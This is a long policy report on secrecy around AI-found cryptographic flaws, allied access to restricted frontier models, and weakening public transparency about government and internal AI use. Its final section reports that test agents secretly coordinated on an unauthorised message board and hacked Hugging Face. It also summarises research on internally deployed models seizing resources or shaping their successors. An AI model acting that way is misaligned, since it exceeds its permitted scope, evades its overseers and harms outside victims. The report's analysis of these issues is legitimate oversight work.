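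The evidence for a discovery is stronger than the evidence for the request. HeadTopics' *KI-Forschung an Kryptografie* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that a new and valid discovery lay behind the concern. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on "something" and could not yet give all the details. Two people familiar with the disclosures said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, which protects much of the web. OpenAI, Anthropic and six other technology companies issued a public statement supporting the move to new encryption, but they did so before the Times report appeared, so the statement is not a response to the claim about a pause.

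In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, The Information reported. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Because the NSA's request is dated only to "weeks" before December, it is unclear whether Chen was following it or had reached the same conclusion on his own.

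### A different discovery: Anthropic's lattice papers

Anthropic's published research caused much of the public alarm, but it was about something else. On 30 November the company released four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two new encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of certain lattice problems for protection against future quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind these standards.

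Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that a group of independent cryptographers concluded the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said that Anthropic had found no better attack on the standards themselves, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. A US official told the Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, and the agency's guidance still directs organisations to the lattice-based standards.

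Anthropic showed its results to the government and to outside cryptographers before publishing them. It published on 30 November, after the reported date of the NSA's request. Either the request did not cover this work, the agency did not object to it, or Anthropic did not fully comply. The publication at least shows that the government had not shut down all of the company's public research on encryption.

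### What authority the NSA would need

The government needs no legal authority to make a request, because the companies can decline it. It would have had difficulty turning this one into an order. The companies reportedly made the discoveries with their own models, so Executive Order 13526 would not cover what they already knew. The NSA could classify its own analysis of the disclosures, and its officials could then refuse to discuss them, but that would not make the companies' research notes classified. The Invention Secrecy Act would apply only if a company sought a patent, and the Atomic Energy Act does not cover encryption.

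The small team could change this. If its members worked under an NSA contract, they would be producing results for the government, and the agency could classify those results. Cleared researchers who saw the NSA's secret findings would also have to protect them, which could limit what they later published about similar work. The Times reported that the agency had spent months using AI to test encryption standards, so it probably has such findings to share. No public reports of a contract for the team had appeared by early December. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense requires a separate agreement for the NSA, and the supply-chain risk designation would complicate any contract with Anthropic.

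The companies would remain free to publish eventually if they cooperated informally, but a contract could give the NSA the final decision. A request that looks like ordinary caution can therefore have lasting effects, depending on the terms of an agreement the public may never see.

### Academic cryptographers against the NSA

The NSA has tried to slow outside research before. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, writing as a private individual, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its conferences might violate weapons export rules. MIT delayed sending out the paper on RSA, then a new encryption method, while its lawyers considered the risk. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' research himself at a conference that October, because the university's lawyer thought the students would be harder to defend. Nobody was prosecuted, and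 in 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing ideas about cryptography would be unconstitutional.

The government has used patent law to restrict private research on cryptography. In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. It lifted both orders within months after protests. In 1981 a study group that included Davida and the NSA recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication, though Davida dissented. Authors could ignore the agency's advice, and public research on cryptography continued to grow.

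The closest precedent for the 2026 request is IBM's decision in the 1970s to keep a method of attacking ciphers secret, which attracted little attention at the time. IBM was designing the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977. IBM's researchers knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and strengthened the design against it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept both the method and its reasons for the design secret. Academics suspected that the unexplained parts hid a back door. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the story in 1994. The method had stayed secret for about 16 years without a court order. The secrecy protected other ciphers from attack, but it also prevented their designers from repairing them.

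### The *Progressive* and Bernstein

In March 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data. Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction, reasoning that wrongly blocking the article would limit the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published similar information in September while the appeal was pending. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article. No appeals court decided whether the "born secret" rule can lawfully bind someone who works from public sources.

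Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, so he sued in 1995. A district court held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it takes place. A panel of the federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that the rules on source code were unlawful, but the court withdrew the decision to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its export rules in 2000, and a judge dismissed the remaining claims in 2003. As Mark and Scher point out, the case is therefore not binding precedent.

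These disputes ended mostly because the information spread or officials backed down. The government won a court order only against *The Progressive*, where it had a statute covering that exact subject and a danger that any judge would recognise. The order kept the article out of print for only about six months. The IBM secret lasted far longer because the company agreed to keep it and few people outside government were looking for the same thing. That lack of outside competition hardly exists for AI companies in 2026, when at least two have reportedly made discoveries serious enough to disclose.

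### How free speech limits secrecy

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to block a publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a history of the Vietnam War, even though the government had produced and classified it. Mark and Scher apply the test from that case to research classification. The test requires the government to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat.

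The government would struggle to meet this test with the encryption discoveries, because its own agencies announced that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. A judge might still accept a ban on a working attack against a system that hospitals or banks could not replace in time. A general ban on cryptography research would be much harder to justify, because it would suppress work that nobody had shown to be dangerous, including work that strengthens encryption.

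Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects a paper more strongly than a model. They argue that it probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which do not communicate ideas to a human reader as source code can. They also expect courts to accept a licensing scheme for releasing models if it has proper procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision, quick access to a judge, and a censor who bears the burden of proof. No court has ruled on the release of a frontier model's weights, so these are predictions. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could have more power to stop a company from releasing a model that breaks codes than to stop its researchers from explaining how the codes fail.

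Officials may also try to persuade a company to stay silent, but they may not threaten it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which concerned a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop a gun rights group. No public account of the NSA's request mentions a threat. But the companies knew that the government had taken Anthropic's models off the market in June, and a company may comply out of fear even if no official threatens it. To win in court, it would need evidence that officials had linked the request to a penalty.

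### Secrecy during repairs

Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately and give it about 90 days to prepare a fix before they publish. The same reasoning supports secrecy about a weakness in encryption, because publishing the method would help attackers immediately and defenders only after they had replaced their systems. Mark and Scher describe a successful case of secrecy from 1940, when American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite works well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, ruled out graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

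But replacing encryption takes much longer than 90 days. Even after moving its target earlier, Cloudflare aims to convert all its products by the end of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Other laboratories, including foreign ones, may well find the same weakness in that time. British intelligence invented a version of RSA in 1973 and kept it secret, and the MIT researchers invented it independently four years later. Secrecy also does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

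The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes. An unrepaired weakness in a common form of encryption may help it collect intelligence, so it has a reason to keep quiet even when disclosure would make most users safer. In the early December announcements, it told the world to upgrade, which suggests that it put defence first in this case, though it could also be using the discoveries.

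Officials can keep the method of attack secret and still tell people which systems to replace. The NSA's guidance partly does this by listing encryption methods to remove, but it doesn't identify which ones the new discoveries affect. Naming them would help a hospital with little money decide what to replace first. It would also show rival researchers where to look, which could help them greatly when models are this good at mathematics. Withholding even the names is therefore reasonable for the first months, but it becomes harder to justify as defenders make repairs and other laboratories become more likely to find the flaw themselves.

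## What other governments do when access is cut off

The US government can pressure OpenAI and Anthropic because both are American companies. Other governments have much less influence over them, although banks, ministries and security agencies in their countries rely on the same models. The export control order of June 2026 made that dependence obvious. A government that fears another cut-off can negotiate for access, pay for a model of its own, or use open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

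### Who had access, and when

The order at first cut off both Americans and foreigners, but selected US organisations got Mythos 5 back within two weeks. Foreign institutions' access "remained in limbo" even after the White House eased the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). A French bank could therefore lose its best tool for finding software flaws for much longer than an American competitor.

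The *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), dated the day after the order, called on the Australian government to act. Tom's Hardware reported that politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to frontier models as "critical infrastructure". In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council called for more European digital autonomy. The council saw the shutdown as a long-feared "kill switch" becoming real, and noted that Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order from President Trump. But it thought a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary office software and cloud hosting was unlikely.

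Allied governments had uneven access before the order. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April. That month, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

The US government was already involved in these negotiations. Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* reports that Japan's government and some of its banks received Mythos in early June, after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised it on a visit to Japan in May. HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*, a Hungarian report based partly on CNBC, adds that Anthropic had to seek special permission from the US government before offering the model to the EU, but it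 does not name a legal basis. If the report is right, allies needed the agreement of both Anthropic and the US administration even before the models were under any export control.

| Body | Known access in 2026 | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview in April; Fable 5 before its June release; GPT-6 Astra before its September release; Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Mythos 5.1 in September |
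| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by mid-September | No Mythos until then; not offered Mythos 5.1 |
| Germany's BSI | Talks with Anthropic in April | No direct testing at that time |
| Japan's government and some banks | Mythos in early June; GPT-5.5-Cyber for major banks in late May | Position after the 12 June order not established |

### Negotiated access

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, but it has a well-funded testing institute that developers give models to before release under voluntary agreements. Four days after the June order, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

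The arrangement failed on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time it had left the British testers out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked for this, but nobody had confirmed it, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Minval's summary of a Financial Times article. Anthropic had said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so there was no general ban on sharing models with Britain in early September.

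Later that month the restriction broadened. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until US officials had reviewed them. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1.

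Britain seems to have regained access within about six weeks of the Mythos 5.1 launch, without any publicly known payment. That makes negotiation the cheapest of the three responses, but Britain's voluntary agreements gave it no way to prevent the interruption. Narayan acknowledged this in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". According to Minval, the Cabinet Office had already ordered in the summer an urgent assessment of what losing access would mean.

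The EU waited longer. Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA access, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported the agency's admission to Project Glasswing as settled. But the two sides spent months arguing over the type and scope of access, and the June order complicated the talks. The European Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 until 10 September, by which time Anthropic had replaced it with a version that ENISA would not get. The AI Act gives the EU legal powers to inspect models, but ENISA wanted to use this one for defence and had to negotiate for it.

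Competition between developers helped the EU. HWSW reported that OpenAI had been working with the EU for about a month before Anthropic's offer, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra by September. A government with two suppliers is less exposed to a dispute between Washington and one of them, such as Washington's dispute with Anthropic, but if both are American, it has no protection against a request that covers both, like the one in September.

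Companies outside the United States can ask for contractual promises. RUSI points to Microsoft's commitment to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. Such a promise has some value, but a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic switched off its models within hours of receiving the June letter.

### National and regional models

Building a model at home avoids reliance on a foreign developer. RUSI reports that a group of industrial partners, including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, has announced plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI gives no budget or completion date. The British government told the Lords that it was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI more generally, with £500 million going directly to British AI companies and £1.1 billion to a plan for AI hardware.

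At about $1.30 to the pound, £1.6 billion is roughly $2.1 billion. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity, so the whole British programme would cover about three weeks of that bill. The comparison is crude, since the British money also has to support many companies, but a British model that matches the frontier looks very unlikely at this level of spending.

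A national model could be useful without matching the frontier. A ministry that wants to summarise letters or translate documents may prefer a weaker model that it can be sure of keeping. Using a weaker model is a bigger problem in cybersecurity, because an attacker with a better one could find the flaws it misses. National models also need chips, and the best chips come from American companies, whose sales Washington can block too.

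The EU has responded with its European Technological Sovereignty Package. It includes an open-source strategy with "EU-grown tools" for AI and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand the infrastructure that frontier models need. Szczepanski (2026) argues in *Fable 5* that Europe has plenty of plans but lacks the technology to stop depending on decisions made elsewhere.

The cut-off did not cause these plans. The Commission presented its package days before the order, and the British government had almost certainly already committed the £1.6 billion that a minister cited four days after it. The cut-off gave supporters a better argument for spending the money, and Reddy, writing from India in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, saw it adding to the same debate about sovereignty.

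### Open weights, many of them Chinese

Using open weights costs a government far less than developing a model, because someone else has already paid for the training. Many "national" models therefore start from a foreign one. RUSI reports that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. In February 2026 Chile's then president, Gabriel Boric, announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model linked to the region's first supercomputing centre.

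RUSI expects US restrictions to push more countries, especially poorer ones, in this direction. That is plausible, but Latam-GPT came four months before the cut-off, and governments would find open models attractive anyway because they cost little and handle local languages better.

Open weights also leave a government dependent on whoever trains the next version. Its copy does not improve and may be well behind newer models within a year. A security agency that runs a Chinese model on its own computers keeps its data from reaching China, but it cannot easily tell whether the training made the model less reliable on certain subjects or more likely to write insecure code.

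### What is known about China

Reuters reports suggest that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), like other buyers, adapts open models instead of training everything itself. In November 2024 the agency reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta whose terms prohibited military use. In October 2025 it reported that about a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese supplier of open models.

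The tenders are weak evidence about 2026. A tender records what a unit wanted to buy, which may differ from what it received, and secret purchases do not appear in public tenders. It is not established what the Chinese state pays for frontier models, which ones run on its secret networks, or whether its agencies receive any before the public does.

It is also unclear whether any Chinese developer has held back a model, or stopped publishing weights, for security reasons. A closed release would not prove it, because companies also keep models closed to charge for them. If Beijing began to treat its strongest models as Washington treated Mythos 5, governments that rely on Chinese open models would keep the copies they had but could lose access to later models.

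According to Anthropic, as cited by RUSI, a Chinese state-sponsored group also used a commercially available Western model, without any government procurement, to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. Restricting access to a stronger model is meant to prevent this kind of use, and excluding allies is a side effect.

### Does restriction defeat itself?

Critics argue that restricting access drives foreign buyers to rivals, so the United States loses customers and influence while the capability spreads anyway. RUSI warns that heavy-handed control could "pave the way for Chinese soft power".

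Events in the months after June give only limited support to the idea that losing access drives foreign customers away from American models. Britain and the EU kept negotiating for access to American models, and neither is known to have replaced one with a Chinese model for security work. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing quickly after the shutdown, which makes a mass departure of foreign customers unlikely. But growth in total revenue could hide losses in some countries, and governments usually take years to change suppliers, so it is too early to rule out a slower move away.

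The quality of open models helps explain why buyers stayed. Researchers measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI put this lag at about four months in 2026 for general capability, and the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. RUSI considers the evidence for such lags contested. It adds that some open models are catching up on cyber benchmarks, but that closed models are still better at the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw.

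Switching permanently to a model four months behind would have been a poor response to losing Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June. Switching makes more sense when a restriction lasts longer. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the British estimate held for that model, open models would match its cyber skills between early August and early November. After that, withholding Mythos Preview from a foreign bank would protect very little, because an attacker could download an equally capable model.

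Defenders of restriction can reply that four months is long enough to be useful. It would cover the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw and leave about a month for customers to install the fix. Foreigners also benefit when an American company fixes software used worldwide. Techzine reports that Glasswing partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 critical flaws in one month, and that Anthropic lets them share findings with security teams and regulators outside the programme.

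But an American partner has little reason to search a tax system used only in Portugal or a hospital network in Poland. Somebody in Europe has to do that, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos only 156 days after Anthropic announced it. At the short end of the British estimate, attackers would have had an equally capable open model about a month before then.

The case for withholding a model from the general public is therefore much stronger than the case for withholding it from allied defenders as well. Excluding them is useful only while the restricted model stays ahead of open models, but a lost customer may stay away for years. The Department of Defense took seven months to remove Claude from its systems, even under orders from its own secretary. A foreign ministry that had rebuilt its software around Qwen would be under no such order to switch back.

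## What the public record no longer shows

People who cannot use a model can still learn about it from published sources such as the developer's system card, independent tests, government reports and contract records. These sources developed around models on general sale. They provide less information when a developer restricts a model, adapts it for an agency or keeps it in-house, though the loss is much smaller for some sources than for others.

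### What each source still shows

Withholding a model from release affects system cards less than other public sources, because a developer can publish one for a model that very few people may use, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic is not known to have published one for Claude Gov, and the public learned from a newspaper why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anyone can benchmark a model that is on general sale, but the developer chooses who tests a restricted one. Testing the public version instead can give misleading results. Opus 4.8 answers the hacking questions that Fable 5 refuses, so an outsider's hacking test of Fable 5 partly measures Opus 4.8, the older model.

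Most federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The Office of Management and Budget's 2025 instructions exempt the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, so a citizen can look up how the Treasury uses AI but not how the NSA does.

Contract records usually list a supplier, a date and a sum. When CDAO announced its four agreements in July 2025, it named the companies and the $200 million ceiling on each. What each side had promised to tell the other became public only through a lawsuit.

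| Source | Restricted release | Government-only version | Privately held model |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Often published | None known for Claude Gov | Only if the developer chooses |
| Outside benchmarks | Only by testers the developer admits | None known | Only by invitation |
| CAISI's reports | Halted since June 2026 | Halted since June 2026 | Halted since June 2026 |
| Federal AI inventories | Civilian uses only | Security agencies exempt | Nothing to list |
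| Contract records | Supplier and sum, if the agency buys directly | Supplier and sum; many terms redacted | None |
| Incident reports | Developer, customer or victim may speak | Mostly up to the agency | Mostly up to the developer, unless an outsider is harmed |

### The halt to CAISI's reports

Until June 2026, CAISI was the main US government body publishing test results on AI models. A week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. CAISI continued testing internally. The White House also told it to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

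The halt has continued even though the reason given for it no longer applies. Agencies finished the review framework by 1 August, but the centre had still not resumed publishing on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report. Congress had begun asking why in August. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money.

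Security may not have been the only motive. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, argued for preserving the centre's role.

CAISI had never published much about unreleased American models, so the clearest loss is its work on Chinese ones. Senator Budd's office (2026) praised that work in a June letter, noting that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese and American models and reported serious security weaknesses in the Chinese ones. In September 2025, for example, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Keeping such results secret protects little, because anyone can download a DeepSeek model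 and run similar tests, but a hospital choosing a cheap model is unlikely to do so.

In July, CAISI's parent body, NIST, announced a separate evaluation platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform may give the public some new measurements, but it does not restore public access to CAISI's security findings. CBS News pointed out that under the new review process, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether one took place.

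### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the strongest American rule on publication. It requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model" or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

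The law defines deploying as making a model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It does not mention the public. A restricted release to 50 companies therefore counts, and so does a sale to the NSA, since an agency is a third party. Giving a model to CAISI mainly for evaluation does not count. On a plain reading, a government-only model needs a report if it is new or substantially modified. The law does not define "substantially modified", so a developer could argue that a version that refuses fewer requests does not need one.

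Even where the duty applies, three provisions limit it:

- The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States". It must describe the redactions and the reasons for them as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.
- The law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between the developer and a federal body.
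- The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government".

The second provision gives federal agencies considerable power over a state law. If an agency's contract forbids the developer to disclose anything about a model, the developer can argue that the duty to publish no longer applies to that model. A vaguer promise of confidentiality would probably not create a strict conflict, so the outcome depends largely on contract wording that the public may never see. Under the third provision, a developer need not assess how an agency might lawfully use a model, however dangerous that use may be.

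SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally, but it mostly informs officials rather than the public. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages risks from internal use. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The state's public records law does not cover these summaries. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about serious incidents once a year, which will not identify any model.

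The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined deploying to include "to use a frontier model", which would have covered internal use directly. Amendments in 2026 brought the act much closer to California's law, so it probably has similar gaps. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

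Congress has also considered federal rules, including two bills described by Tech Policy Press. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency and independent audits. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident, but the public would learn of the incident only if someone chose to announce it.

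### The European exclusion

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. If a police force later uses the same system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

The military exemption in the EU's AI Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products. The act regulates general-purpose models separately, so a company that sells a model to European customers keeps its duties for that model even if an army also uses it. If a French defence contractor builds a targeting tool on a commercial model, the tool is outside the act, but the model's developer must still document the original model for the EU's AI Office and publish a summary of its training data. Most of the documentation stays with officials, and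 none of it has to describe the military version.

The act also does little to regulate a model that never goes on the market. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market, and its preamble suggests that a model is not on the market when a company uses it for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others and people's rights are not affected. The act might cover a developer that uses a private model to write software for paying customers, because that use could count as "essential", but a developer that uses the model only for its own research could plausibly argue that the act does not cover it.

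### Models used only inside the company

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, examined how developers use their own models internally in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues, 2025). The report starts from the premise that a model that can do AI research is most valuable to its developer as a researcher. The developer therefore has a commercial incentive to use it in-house before selling it, or instead of selling it. If it does, each model can help build the next, and the gap between what the company has and what outsiders know about could grow quickly.

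Apollo saw two main dangers. A model with goals its developer did not intend might use its access to code and computers to gain resources or to influence the training of its successors. Or a model might work as intended and give one company enough economic or political power to escape democratic control before any government noticed. Apollo pointed out that laboratories handling pathogens, by comparison, face rules long before they have anything to sell.

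Much of this was a projection when Apollo published the report in April 2025. In autumn 2026, accounts from inside OpenAI and Anthropic described strong models that employees considered too powerful to release, which makes the first step of the argument look much more realistic. These accounts do not establish that either danger has materialised, and a model can stay private for more ordinary reasons, such as cost.

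Apollo recommended that developers extend their safety policies to internal use and share selected information with governments. Under the second proposal, the public would know no more than it does now. The proposal could also widen the imbalance that concerns critics of state access, because officials would know about the strongest private models while voters, customers and foreign governments did not.

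*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identified three weaknesses in how American and European rules treat internal deployment: unclear scope, checks made at a single point in time, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them. California's quarterly summaries partly address the second, since internal models change constantly and a single report soon becomes outdated. They don't address the third, because the developer writes the summary and the state has no tests of its own to compare it with.

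### Suing for the records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 working days to decide, though many agencies take far longer, and a requester who gets no answer can sue. The act covers only records that agencies hold, so nobody can use it to learn about a model that a company has never discussed with the government.

Four exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act matter most for AI. Exemption 1 protects properly classified material, and Exemption 3 protects material that another statute keeps secret. Exemption 4 covers "trade secrets and commercial or financial information" that a company supplied in confidence. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, information has counted as confidential if the company normally keeps it private, at least when the government promised to do the same. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations,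 such as drafts and legal advice.

The Intercept got its records of the Pentagon's AI contracts by suing with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit. It published its findings in September 2026, about 14 months after the original contracts and six months after the amendment for classified networks. The government cited both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality for redactions in the 400-odd pages it released, so a redaction made to protect the company can also hide information about the state, and vice versa.

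The dispute Biddle reported over the "minimal refusal rates" clause exposed another weakness of the method, since a requester cannot check the agency's files to see whether it sent the right version.

A second lawsuit has moved faster but produced almost nothing. On 7 August 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy (2026) asked four agencies for records on the secret review framework. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September, sought "expedited disclosure of the rules". Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the Office of Science and Technology Policy soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. The group then narrowed its request to four subjects, including the framework, the identity of the trusted partners and the government's legal authority.

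On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found on those subjects, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a small site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, and noted that it came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

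The agencies had to list the documents they refused to release. The list includes the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after the White House called off the first signing.

The government claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for the framework. Exemption 1 applies only to classified material, which is hard to reconcile with the government's earlier explanation. When the lawsuit began, a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by saying that if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Perhaps part of the framework was already classified and the spokesperson meant the rest. Officials may also have classified it after the request arrived, which the rules allow if a senior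 official supervises the decision.

The claim to Exemption 5 also looks doubtful. The exemption gives much more protection to the discussion that leads to a policy than to the finished policy. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to papers that an agency had exchanged with outsiders pursuing their own interests. Officials would struggle to call the framework's text an internal document if they gave it to OpenAI and its competitors in August.

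Courts can require an agency to better explain why it withheld records. In a separate case, a judge found that the Department of Defense had not adequately justified an exemption it claimed against a journalist who asked about its use of AI, according to Mealey's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says*. But judges seldom overrule a decision to classify. The Freedom of Information Act therefore works best for contracts, where much of the text is ordinary business, and worst for intelligence agencies' use of AI, which the American Civil Liberties Union sued to learn about (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, 2024).

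### If Hugging Face had been a classified network

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills. In late August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

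Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in first. It was a separate company with its own reasons to warn its users, so OpenAI could not have kept the break-in quiet. OpenAI could still have stayed silent about its own part, but that became risky once the attack was public, because anyone who traced it back to OpenAI could have exposed the company.

California's law might not have required a report. Critical safety incidents under the law include events involving death or injury, or catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face. The hidden message board could be evidence of deception, but OpenAI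 could argue that the agents were trying to complete their test and did not intend to deceive anyone. Because such reports are confidential, the public could not easily find out how OpenAI interpreted the law.

If agents on a classified network behaved in the same way, they would break into another unit's files instead of an outside company's, because the network has no internet connection. The victim would be a government office whose staff are not allowed to discuss the network in public. If the intrusion reached a defence contractor's own computers, the contractor would generally have to tell the department within 72 hours, but it would have no duty to tell anyone else.

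The developer might never learn of an incident involving its model. Anthropic told a court that it could not see how the department used its installed model, so it could not report an incident it had not discovered. OpenAI's cleared engineers might notice one, but they could not lawfully describe a classified incident to a state emergency office. An outside group such as METR could investigate only if the government gave it access. Most likely, the department alone would decide whether anyone else learned of the incident.

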